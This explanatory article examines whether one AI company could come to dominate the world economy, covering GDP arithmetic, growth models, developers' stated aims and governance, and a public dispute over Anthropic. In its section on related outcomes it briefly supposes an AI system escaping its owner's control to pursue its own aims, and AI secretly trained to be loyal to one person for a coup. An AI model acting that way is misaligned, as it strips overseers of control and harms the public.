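# Economic domination by a single AI developer

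## What it would mean for one AI company to dominate the economy

Economic domination by a single AI developer is a hypothetical outcome in which one company that builds artificial intelligence controls so much of the world's production that no rival or group of rivals can constrain it economically. No company has come close. People take the idea seriously because the leading developers say they are building systems that could do most or all of the work people are now paid to do, and the owner of such systems would have something like an enormous private workforce.

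People who argue about one AI company dominating the economy tend to mix up three questions: whether the company's plan aims at domination, whether domination would follow if the plan worked, and whether it would be good or bad. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, recounted a dispute over whether the chief executive of the developer Anthropic had said it might become the world's only private company. Anthropic denies that he said this. The dispute was about intentions, but a company could come to dominate the economy without intending to.

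### The technology and its makers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do for pay, at least as well as they do. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. Both terms leave out physical work. An AGI could plan a factory, but machines and people would still have to build it, which matters for any claim about total output.

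A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their competitors include Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. All of them need expensive compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $480 million. Kahn reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes such costs naturally concentrate economic power, but that he considers this very different from a future with only one or a few companies.

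### Four things "dominant" can mean

A company might have a monopoly in the market for AI models, though that market could be a small part of the world economy. It might instead take a large share of world revenue, the money that all businesses receive from sales. It might account for a large share of world value added, where a firm's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Or other firms might depend on it so heavily that it could direct or stop production that it neither owns nor earns much from.

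Revenue and value added are the two measures people confuse most often. GDP, the standard measure of an economy's output, is the sum of value added. Imagine an economy with four firms. A power company sells $30 of electricity to a data-centre operator. The operator rents $80 of compute to an AI developer, which sells $100 of AI services to a law firm. The law firm charges the public $250 for advice.

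| Firm | Buys from other firms | Revenue | Value added | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | $0 | $30 | $30 | 12% |
| Data-centre operator | $30 | $80 | $50 | 20% |
| AI developer | $80 | $100 | $20 | 8% |
| Law firm | $100 | $250 | $150 | 60% |
| Total | | $460 | $250 | 100% |

GDP is $250, the price consumers paid for the advice. The firms' revenues add up to $460 because each firm's sales include the cost of everything upstream. The developer's revenue equals 40% of GDP, but it produces only 8% of GDP. If it bought the data centre, its revenue would stay at $100 while its value added rose to $70, or 28% of GDP. A company can therefore greatly raise its share of output by owning more of its supply chain, without selling more.

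UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, called comparing companies' sales with countries' GDP "conceptually flawed" in *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?* (2002). It instead used company accounts to estimate each firm's value added, summing salaries and benefits, depreciation and amortisation (the yearly loss in value of the firm's assets), and pre-tax income. Fortune's page for its *Global 500* (2026) still makes the flawed comparison, putting the $43.1 trillion revenue of the 500 largest companies at more than a third of world GDP. The arithmetic is correct, but those companies do not produce a third of the world's output.

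*Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) discusses a figure that needs similar care. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market exceeds $30 trillion a year, about a quarter of world GDP. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it captured every sale in its market, and Anthropic was reportedly counting all the work that AI models could do. The number is therefore a theoretical ceiling on sales, not a forecast or a share of output. News about AI companies also often cites run-rate revenue, which extrapolates actual recent revenue, usually a month's, to a full year.

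### Where companies and countries stand now

According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP and no country earns more than a quarter. The claim about companies is based on Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion is about 0.6% of a world GDP of $110 trillion. This comparison makes the mistake just described, but the conclusion still holds. A firm's value added is normally smaller than its revenue, so Walmart's true share must be even lower. Amazon has since overtaken Walmart, with 2025 revenue above $700 billion according to Fortune (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output that year at $118.2 trillion, so the ratio is still about 0.6%.

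Measured by value added, the biggest companies are comparable to mid-sized national economies. UNCTAD's largest company in 2000 was Exxon, at $63 billion, about the size of the economies of Chile or Pakistan. Canback's *Comparing Country and Company Size* ranks Amazon first among American companies in 2025 and about 63rd if it were a country, though this is one consultancy's rough estimate. The older data also show no clear, steady upward trend. UNCTAD calculated that the 100 largest multinationals grew from 3.5% of world GDP in 1990 to 4.3% in 2000, while the share of the top 50 slipped. *Are Multinationals Really Bigger Than Nations?* (De Grauwe and Camerman, 2003) found no evidence that multinationals had grown relative to nations over twenty years.

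Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the IMF's October forecasts, lists the United States at $32.64 trillion, now slightly more than a quarter of the world total (25.5%), and China at $21.55 trillion, about 17%. Together with Germany and Japan, they make up roughly half of the world economy.

### A ladder: 1%, 10% and more than half

One per cent of world output is about $1.3 trillion of value added a year, nearly twice Amazon's revenue. A company of that size could outbid almost anyone for chips, staff and smaller rivals, and would have great lobbying power. It would still be subject to the laws of a much larger state, which could tax it, sue it or break it up.

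At 10% of world output, or $12.8 trillion, the company would produce more than Germany and Japan together, and only two countries would have larger economies. Governments would probably have to negotiate with it much as they do with a great power, since its taxes might fund a large part of some national budgets and its departure would cause a recession. But others would still produce 90% of the world's output, and a determined coalition could do without the company.

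If the company's share were above 50%, no such coalition would be as large as the company. A share above half is the usual test case for economic domination, and the reasons for setting the threshold there come from growth theory.

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed an earlier set of thresholds for AI firms in *The Windfall Clause*. Developers would promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, at rates that rise when profits pass 0.1%, 1% and 10% of gross world product. These thresholds are harder to reach than they look beside the ones above, because profit is only part of value added, which also includes wages and depreciation. A company with profits worth 1% of gross world product would therefore account for more than 1% of world output.

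### Growth as a route to a decisive strategic advantage

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other things that is "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Whether a lead is sufficient depends on the holder's surroundings. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from attack, both now and later.

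*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explores how a leading country could come to dominate through economic growth rather than the more obvious route of military force. It would not have to attack anyone or break any international norm. Economies have long grown roughly exponentially, and two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. AI that could do both mental and physical work might change this, because an economy could spend its output on making more labour, which would make more output, and the growth rate itself would rise.

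Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. It implies that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Take two sealed-off economies with outputs of 60 and 40, and set k so that they begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year. After ten years the outputs are 150 and 67, and the larger economy's share has gone from 60% to 69%. After fifteen years they are 600 and 100, and the share is 86%. (Soon afterwards the formula runs off to infinity, so it can only describe a stretch of time before some physical limit bites.)

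The 50% figure arises because real economies trade, so the relevant comparison is between trading blocs. A leader with a quarter of world output could not pull away alone, since the other three quarters could trade among themselves and grow faster. A leader with more than half could refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else, or threaten to refuse to get terms that preserved its lead.

Passing the halfway mark would make this possible but not guarantee it. 80,000 Hours lists what else the leader would have to do: give up some output at first by losing trade, stop its technology from spreading, and accept the risk that a faction inside it might later use the same strategy. Forethought calls its own conclusions tentative, sets aside the chance that others would intervene by force, and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. If those economists are right, a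 company with 51% of output would stay at 51%, the rest of the world would produce nearly as much, and half would be too low a threshold for dominance.

### Outcomes that resemble domination by one company

A handful of dominant companies would also concentrate wealth. The economist Noah Smith worries in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that a relatively small number of people could then control most of the purchasing power in the economy. But if one of these companies refused a customer, the customer could go to another, and the companies could undercut each other on price. Customers would not have this protection if there were only one company, or if several colluded.

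A country's dominance would be measured differently because GDP counts output where it is produced, regardless of who owns the producer. A robot factory in Germany adds to German GDP even if a Californian company owns it. One company could therefore in principle produce more than half of world output without any country doing so, and the United States could produce more than half with a dozen AI companies competing for customers. Forethought considers a country more likely to dominate overall. A company would find it easier to act as a unit and keep its technology to itself, but it is subject to a government.

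In a coup, a small group uses AI to seize existing institutions. 80,000 Hours describes, for instance, military AI systems secretly trained to be loyal to one person. Such a group might need only a tiny share of GDP. A coup and economic domination could reinforce each other, since wealth buys political influence and control of a state makes it easier to get rich.

Finally, an AI system might escape its owner's control and pursue its own aims. The company's accounts could then show an enormous share of world output even though nobody at the company decided what happened to that output. A company dominates the economy only if people there still direct its AI systems.

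### Two hard cases

A company that sold excellent AI to everyone at close to cost could have a small share of GDP. Suppose the developer in the four-firm economy above cuts its price from $100 to $81. Its value added drops from $20 to $1. The law firm's value added rises by $19 if it keeps charging $250, and the developer's share of GDP falls to 0.4%, although its AI does as much work as before.

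Whether such a company dominates depends on why its price is low. Smith argues that investors expect AI companies to compete with each other, which limits how much they can profit from what they create. If competition holds the price down, customers can leave, so the company doesn't control them. If the company has no competitors and chooses to charge little, it could raise the price at any time, and its small share of GDP understates its power. However, value added includes wages and depreciation as well as profit, so a company that owned vast data centres and robot factories could sell at cost and still account for a large share of world output.

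The harder case is a company with modest revenue whose withdrawal would halt most production. Its sales can look small just because its supply has never failed. Economists do have a reason to judge a supplier's importance by its sales. Under perfect competition, Hulten's theorem holds that a small loss of efficiency in one part of the economy lowers total output by that loss times the part's sales as a share of GDP. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee 2025) explains why this fails for large shocks. Oil sales rose from about 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% after a decade of embargoes and revolution, because buyers could not easily do without oil and paid whatever it cost. A further shock of the same size would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972.

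A company in that position would meet the definition of economic domination with far less than half of world output, provided that it could carry out the threat and that customers could not replace it before they ran out of money or supplies. Whether customers could replace it in time depends partly on how well they prepare. Kahn relays a report that the British government is assessing what it would cost the country to lose access to leading American models, and Britain is putting £1.1 billion into an AI hardware plan and £500 million into a fund for domestic AI. Carrying out the threat may be harder than it seems. In June 2026 the Trump administration, not Anthropic, temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which partly prompted the British review.

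## What the leading AI developers say they are aiming for

No leading AI developer has published a plan to dominate the economy, and most have published warnings about concentrated power. These companies also say they are building AI to do most paid work. One has told investors that its potential market is nearly as large as the whole American economy, and another was reportedly preparing to make the same claim about its own. These statements are compatible, but they differ in kind and deserve different amounts of trust.

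An aim is what a company promises to work towards. A forecast is what its leaders expect to happen, whether or not they want it. A sales pitch is meant to raise money or win customers. A company gives up almost nothing by stating a noble aim, and it benefits from making an exciting pitch. A share prospectus is more credible than most company statements because investors can sue over falsehoods in it, although lawyers also list every risk they can think of.

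### OpenAI

OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab when it published its *Charter* in April 2018. The *Charter* defined the lab's goal, AGI, in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", and, in some circumstances, to stop competing with a rival and help it instead.

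In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could become $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high matters only if profits are enormous. Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained the reasoning that May in an on-stage interview with Connie Loizos of TechCrunch. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" (a light cone is the region of space and time that anything starting from here could reach), and he did not think one group of investors should own that.

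The best-known remark of this sort comes from Cade Metz's profile of Altman in The New York Times, *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be* (March 2023). Metz wrote that Altman's "grand idea" was that OpenAI would capture much of the world's wealth by creating AGI and then redistribute it to the people. The sentence is Metz's summary, though people often repeat it as a quotation from Altman. Altman himself suggested figures of $100 billion, $1 trillion and $100 trillion, and was unsure how the company would distribute the money. The largest figure is close to the world's total output in 2023. If Metz's summary is fair, Altman was forecasting something like economic domination and aiming to give the proceeds away.

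OpenAI later dropped the cap. In a letter to employees in May 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. That October the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and issued ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26% and kept the right to appoint the directors. As a result, there will be no cap if one company does come to dominate, which is the situation OpenAI designed it for.

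OpenAI's current statement of aims is *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated 26 April 2026. Altman wrote that future power could either be held by "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or be decentralised among people. He called the second outcome much better and said OpenAI aims to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". The first of the five principles commits OpenAI to resisting the consolidation of power, partly by giving everyone access to AI and partly by having key decisions about AI made democratically, not only by AI labs.

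Altman's alternative to control of AI by a handful of companies is wide access. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that he does not offer the other obvious alternative, many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain a central supplier and still present itself as decentralising power. If everyone on Earth used OpenAI's models and nobody else sold anything comparable, OpenAI would have met its goal on access but could still cut off a customer, a city or a country.

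The principles also bear on how large OpenAI might become. Altman acknowledged that some of what the company does looks "weird": it buys huge amounts of compute while its revenue is relatively small, it is vertically integrating (taking over more stages of its own supply chain), and it is pushing for data centres all around the world. He explained that universal prosperity requires cheap and plentiful infrastructure. That may be so, but vertical integration can also increase a company's share of output, even if the company does it to lower its customers' costs. In the four-firm example above, it raised the AI developer's share of GDP from 8% to 28% without the developer selling anything more.

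Altman wrote that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part in creating value, which leaves the main work of sharing the gains to governments. He described no procedure for democratic decisions, and The Decoder asked how they were supposed to work while AI labs put millions of dollars into political lobbying. The fifth principle, adaptability, lets OpenAI revise the others. Altman promised to be open about any change and gave the example that OpenAI might at times have to trade some of its users' empowerment for more resilience against new dangers. Presumably it would then restrict what people could do with its most powerful models, so the promise of wide access is weakest for the models that would matter most to the balance of power.

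### Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders have written more than OpenAI's about the danger of concentrated power and have been more specific about who might abuse it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei pictured a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, and those people moved to other work. Amodei expects AI to be a general substitute for human labour, so workers who change jobs might find AI already doing the new one too.

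To show how AI could concentrate wealth, Amodei compared the present with America's Gilded Age. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had more than that, with most of AI's economic effect still to come. Amodei thought it plausible that AI companies, chipmakers and the firms that build on AI could together take in about $3 trillion a year, and that some personal fortunes could reach trillions of dollars.

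Amodei saw a political danger in this. People have leverage over their governments partly because the economy needs their work, and democracy may stop functioning if they lose that leverage. He also worried that data-centre construction already accounted for a substantial part of American growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies. He listed AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, while admitting that this was awkward for the head of one to say. These companies control the data centres and know best how to use the models, and some have daily contact with many millions of people.

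The $3 trillion is between 2% and 3% of world GDP, far below the test case of more than half of world output. A whole industry would share it, and because it is revenue, it overstates value added. In January 2026, then, Amodei was forecasting extreme private wealth and dangerous political influence, but not that one company would produce more than the rest of the world combined.

Anthropic has also written its concern into *Claude's Constitution*, the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power in extreme and illegitimate ways. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, who could refuse. If AI did their work, that check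 would disappear unless the AI could refuse too.

How far this would restrain a company that was growing dominant depends on what counts as "illegitimate". Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a process widely recognised as fair, whether the power stays accountable and can later be contested or undone, and whether the person is acting openly. Fraud and coups fail these tests. A company that reached half of world output by selling a better product would meet the test of fair process and might meet the test of openness. It could still fail on accountability, because by then no rival or group of rivals could constrain it. But Claude would not see a seizure of power in any one of the millions of ordinary sales that got the company there.

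Anthropic's most formal account of its purpose is the prospectus for its share sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the filing of 26 October contained both a promise to "bring forth an age of miracles" and warnings of "existential risks to society". TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026) quoted the co-founders' opening letter, in which they call AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history". These phrases serve partly to state the company's aims and partly to attract investors. Anthropic's legal structure is more informative because it determines who would control the company if it became dominant.

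Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes the company as a public benefit corporation whose specific purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law requires the company to balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects, but does not specify how much weight each should get.

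Control of Anthropic is split between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's special stock nor the founders' special share carries a right to profits. Investors who bought ordinary stock have a claim on the profits but very little control. The sale still raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

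In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) read the arrangement as leaving the founders in charge more or less indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. On this reading, the trust takes over once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz considered the trust a good governance body, but not one built around AI safety. If Anthropic came to control most of the world's production, at most a few dozen people would choose its direction, and the public would have no vote.

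Mowshowitz identified the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", which means having AI do the research that produces better AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic could therefore follow the plan without wanting dominance, if it believes that it would otherwise fall behind. He also noted that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It supports a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier", under which the makers of the most advanced models would slow down, but only if the whole industry takes part.

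### What Anthropic's $30 trillion estimate means

The figure people most often cite as evidence of Anthropic's ambition is its total addressable market of more than $30 trillion a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing to give investors this figure. It is a ceiling on sales, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic to Tell Investors It Has Potential Revenue* pointed out that Anthropic would need a 100% monopoly to reach it.

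To estimate its market, Anthropic reportedly started from all the work that AI models could do, rather than from what customers spend on software, as a software company normally would. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that this amounts to counting the labour market for that work, since Claude can now write code from start to finish, while older software only helped programmers write it. Workers earn roughly half of the world's income, or about $60 trillion a year, so an estimate of $30 trillion implies that AI could do work worth about half of what all the world's workers earn. This strong claim about the technology fits what Amodei wrote in January about a general substitute for labour.

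It is a much weaker guide to Anthropic's sales, because rivals will take some of the business and the price of the work will fall. Suppose AI did all $30 trillion of this work at a tenth of what it costs now. Customers would pay $3 trillion, the same figure Amodei gave in January for the whole industry. If three developers split the sales evenly, each would take in $1 trillion, or less than 1% of world output, and its value added would be lower still. Customers would probably buy more work once it was cheap, so the true total could be larger. A developer's revenue would approach the wages its AI replaces only if the developer had no serious competitor and could charge nearly what a human would.

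Other companies have made similar estimates. Uber claimed a market of $6 trillion in 2019 by counting every mile travelled by car and public transport, and SpaceX claimed $28.5 trillion in 2026. The newsletter editor Fred Hickey called Anthropic's figure absurd because US GDP is only $32.5 trillion. The comparison is weak, since Anthropic sells worldwide. Brunicki made the better objection that specialised models built on cheap open-source systems could keep Anthropic from capturing much of the market. He expected professional investors to treat the estimate as a kind of mission statement and to build their own forecasts from contracts and planned products. Anthropic's reported revenue target for 2028 is at most $200 billion, less than 1% of the $30 trillion.

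The estimate is a sales pitch that contains a forecast about technology. It is reasonable evidence that Anthropic expects AI to be able to do a very large part of the world's mental work, but not that Anthropic plans or expects to be the only company selling such AI.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's companies

Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. It grew out of a London start-up whose slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the start-up, told The Guardian in August 2025 that AI's effect could be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution's and perhaps ten times as fast. He expected great prosperity and said it had to be distributed fairly, but called that more of a political question. Hassabis has also proposed an oversight body for AI modelled on FINRA, the organisation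 through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers.

These aims mostly leave open who would control the gains. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary profit-making company. If Google DeepMind built the first AGI, the profits would go to Alphabet's shareholders unless governments decided otherwise. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half the shareholder votes in 2025, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

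In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote that his company wanted to give everyone a superintelligence to use for their own purposes. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He returned to the subject in August 2026 in a manifesto of about 6,000 words. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, he has argued that extreme concentration of AI power could create risks of its own.

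Zuckerberg distinguishes AI that people direct from AI that a central body directs, but this distinction does not settle who owns the machines. Even a personal assistant depends on Meta if it runs in Meta's data centres, and Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes at Meta. In 2025 he also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. As The Decoder observed of Altman, Zuckerberg promises to put AI in everybody's hands while running a company that would continue to supply it.

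Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the universe", and merged it into SpaceX in February 2026. In August 2025 he announced an xAI project called Macrohard, a play on the name Microsoft. He reasoned that because software companies make no physical goods, AI should in principle be able to simulate them entirely. A developer that managed this would replace whole firms, whereas most AI companies sell tools to firms. Musk's car company, Tesla, is developing humanoid robots, and its *Master Plan Part IV* (September 2025) promises "sustainable abundance", with robots taking on monotonous and dangerous jobs. The robots matter because AGI alone does only mental work, and a company would find it hard to reach half of world output without physical production.

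Musk has also come closer than the other leaders to forecasting domination outright. Gizmodo quotes his prediction that SpaceX, if it met its goals, would one day be worth "more than the rest of Earth". A company's market value is what investors will pay for its future profits, so they would have to expect SpaceX to earn more than all other property owners combined. To do that, it would almost certainly have to produce an enormous share of the world's output. However, Musk's remark was unofficial, and he had shares to sell. The company's official claim to investors was the $28.5 trillion market, which is subject to the same doubts as Anthropic's.

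### The dispute over the "only private company"

The most direct accusation that a developer wants to dominate the economy was made against Anthropic in August 2026, and it is based on hearsay. Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the podcast *All-In* that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said, in effect, that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn reports that Baker took this as a sign of a "maximalist" vision in which only Anthropic and the American government would decide who could use extremely powerful AI. David Sacks, a host of the podcast and formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, called it "hubristic". He also repeated an older charge of regulatory capture, that Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would drive out start-ups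 and open-source models.

Anthropic staff immediately denied the story. Sholto Douglas called it "completely false", and Sasha de Marigny, the company's head of communications, called it "complete and utter nonsense". Baker thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight", but wrote that the larger issue was that several very serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it. He wrote that they found it believable because it was consistent with Amodei's public messaging.

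The evidence that Amodei made the remark is therefore poor. Baker did not hear it himself, and in the statement that started the dispute he named no witness and gave no date or occasion. When Douglas contradicted him, he did not defend the story. Sacks later pointed out, correctly, that Amodei had never personally addressed the claim, but his company, Anthropic, had flatly denied it. Many people believe the rumour, which reflects Anthropic's reputation but is very weak evidence of what its chief executive said. Even if the remark were genuine, it would be a forecast. Baker and Sacks treated it as an aim, but it could equally have been a warning.

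A similar quarrel took place a year earlier, in 2025, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that Amodei thought AI so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". An Nvidia spokesperson then accused him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" (Fortune, 2025). Many of Baker's podcast listeners therefore already knew the general charge.

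Amodei replied to Baker in mid-August 2026 with a long post on X. He denied that the choice is between using regulation to concentrate AI in a few chosen companies and distributing it widely. He argued that regulation can restrain powerful companies as well as protect them, just as courts, however stuffy and elitist they may seem, defend vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also wrote that AI tends "*structurally*" to concentrate power, with or without regulation. He attributed this mainly to the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. If ability depends on compute, the companies that can afford the most compute will have the most capable models.

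He did not think open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would solve this. People who download a model still need chips to run it, so power would shift somewhat towards whoever has the most chips, which Amodei wrote are roughly the same frontier developers, plus perhaps the hardware companies. But he also said, in Kahn's paraphrase, that expecting this was a long way from expecting a world with just one company or a handful, and he has elsewhere predicted three or four competing AI firms. These positions are compatible because a handful of developers could hold a great deal of power over the economy while millions of other companies carried on, just as a few firms dominate aircraft manufacturing without running the airlines.

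It is less clear whether Amodei's account of the technology leaves room for several developers. If more compute produces better AI, and better AI earns the money to buy more compute, the leader's advantage could keep growing. Amodei gave no reason in the post why concentration would stop at several companies.

He answered the charge of regulatory capture by pointing to the details of rules that Anthropic had supported. By his account, California's AI safety law, SB 53, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and the federal testing that Anthropic favours would be more demanding for the most advanced models. "Pacing the Frontier", carried out as Anthropic would like, would moderate the leaders without constraining those catching up. Such exemptions help small companies but do less to prevent domination, because the rivals most able to stop a leader are the other frontier developers,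 and the same rules would bind them. The pacing proposal is the exception, since it would narrow the gap between the leaders and everyone else, but Anthropic will not adopt it unless its competitors do.

Sacks was not persuaded. He wrote that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would be held up waiting for approval and the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. He said Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". That description of Amodei's view does not match his post, which asks for rules that leave room for open-weight models. But Sacks's worry does not depend on the rumour about Amodei. If a regulator decides which models may go on sale, the companies best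 at satisfying the regulator gain an advantage, even if the rules were not meant to favour them.

Kahn took Amodei's side on this point, observing that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. The example shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model. If Amodei is right that compute concentrates power by itself, frontier AI would stay concentrated even if Sacks got his way and there were no regulator.

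Amodei went further the following month. In remarks that the journalist Rupar (2026) posted on 13 September, he said it had "always been very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and that the government and the public needed to have a stake. *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reported that he leaned towards joint governance rather than sole control by the government. Amodei gave this as his reason for supporting regulation, so by a "stake" he seems to have meant a say in decisions rather than a share of the company. Under the prospectus that Anthropic filed six weeks later, the public had no such say in the company's governance, and the founders and the trust kept the deciding votes.

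## The argument that success on these plans leads to one dominant company

People who expect one developer to dominate the economy start from what developers say the technology will do, add claims about competition and politics, and conclude that the most successful developer would end up with most of the world's production. The argument does not depend on the developer's leaders lying about their aims. In its strongest form, it has five premises.

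1. AI will do nearly all paid work. It will do the mental work first and then, through robots that it helps to design and run, most of the physical work.
2. AI will do the research that improves AI, so the leading developer's advantage will grow.
3. Rivals will not catch up before that advantage becomes decisive.
4. The leader will keep much of the value its AI creates, either by renting the AI out or by using it to run businesses itself.
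5. Nobody outside the industry, and in particular no government, will stop it.

Premise 1 would not be enough even if one company did all the work. Wages are only about half of the world's income, so a company that replaced every worker and charged their present wages would have revenue equal to about half of world output, and its value added would be lower. To get well past half, it would also have to own many of the world's factories and machines, or expand production so much that today's economy became a small part of the total. The argument therefore depends mainly on growth, which is why it needs the premise about research.

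Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast, and a rival is twelve months behind the leader. Before the rival gets the same AI, the leader makes ten years of progress at the old speed. The rival is still only twelve months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as wide as before. (Ten is an illustration, not an estimate.)

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gave premise 1 a 70% chance, and each later premise a 70% chance if the earlier ones held, would give all five a 17% chance of being true. That is low given that each premise seems likely, but high for an outcome with no precedent. The chance of one company dominating would then be at least 17%, since it could also happen in other ways, for instance if a government merged its country's developers.

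### Which premises the developers accept

Developers assert premise 1. OpenAI's definition of AGI includes most of it, and Anthropic's $30 trillion market estimate depends on it. Anthropic made a similar claim to investors in a pitch deck reported by AIwire (2023), which said its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". Musk's companies go further than most by also promising to automate physical work.

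They largely assert premise 2 as well. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that AI was "already substantially accelerating" Anthropic's work on its next models. That is a claim about Anthropic's speed, but the company's lead would grow only if AI sped up its rivals' research less, or later.

Amodei and Altman now reject premise 3, at least in public. The 2023 pitch deck predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those models now exist, and Amodei expects three or four competing companies. Altman, whose company once planned for a single dominant effort, now expects many.

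The developers leave premise 4 open. Altman has compared AI to the transistor. *AI Scales Logarithmically, Costs Drop 10x Yearly, Value Explodes* summarizes his point as being that the gains from transistors spread widely and did not collect in transistor companies. In an interview with the investor Nikhil Kamath, reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said he was uneasy that a few fast-growing companies "will power so much of the economy". But a company can power an economy without keeping most of the proceeds, as electricity suppliers do.

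As for premise 5, several developers ask outsiders to restrain them. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that the right rules could "institutionally constrain the power of the frontier AI companies". He does not want the premise to hold, but that does not settle whether governments will act.

Success on the developers' plans would therefore lead to domination if premises 3, 4 and 5 are also true, but not by itself. A plan to build AGI could succeed completely, with AI doing nearly all paid work, and still leave five companies selling it at close to cost. No leading developer has declared domination as an aim.

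### Why companies stop growing

A company that produced more than half of world output would be many times larger than any organisation that has ever existed. Most large companies suffer from slow decisions and internal politics, so the argument needs some reason to think an AI company would not.

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when people could buy what they need from each other. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each transaction. An employer can instead make one contract in which a worker agrees to follow instructions within limits, and settle the details later.

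This led Coase to ask why one big firm does not produce everything. He gave three possible reasons. Each extra transaction may cost more to organise than the last. A manager who oversees more may make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. And some inputs may cost a large firm more, for example because people would rather run their own small business than a department of a big one. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as carrying it out in the market or organising it in another firm.

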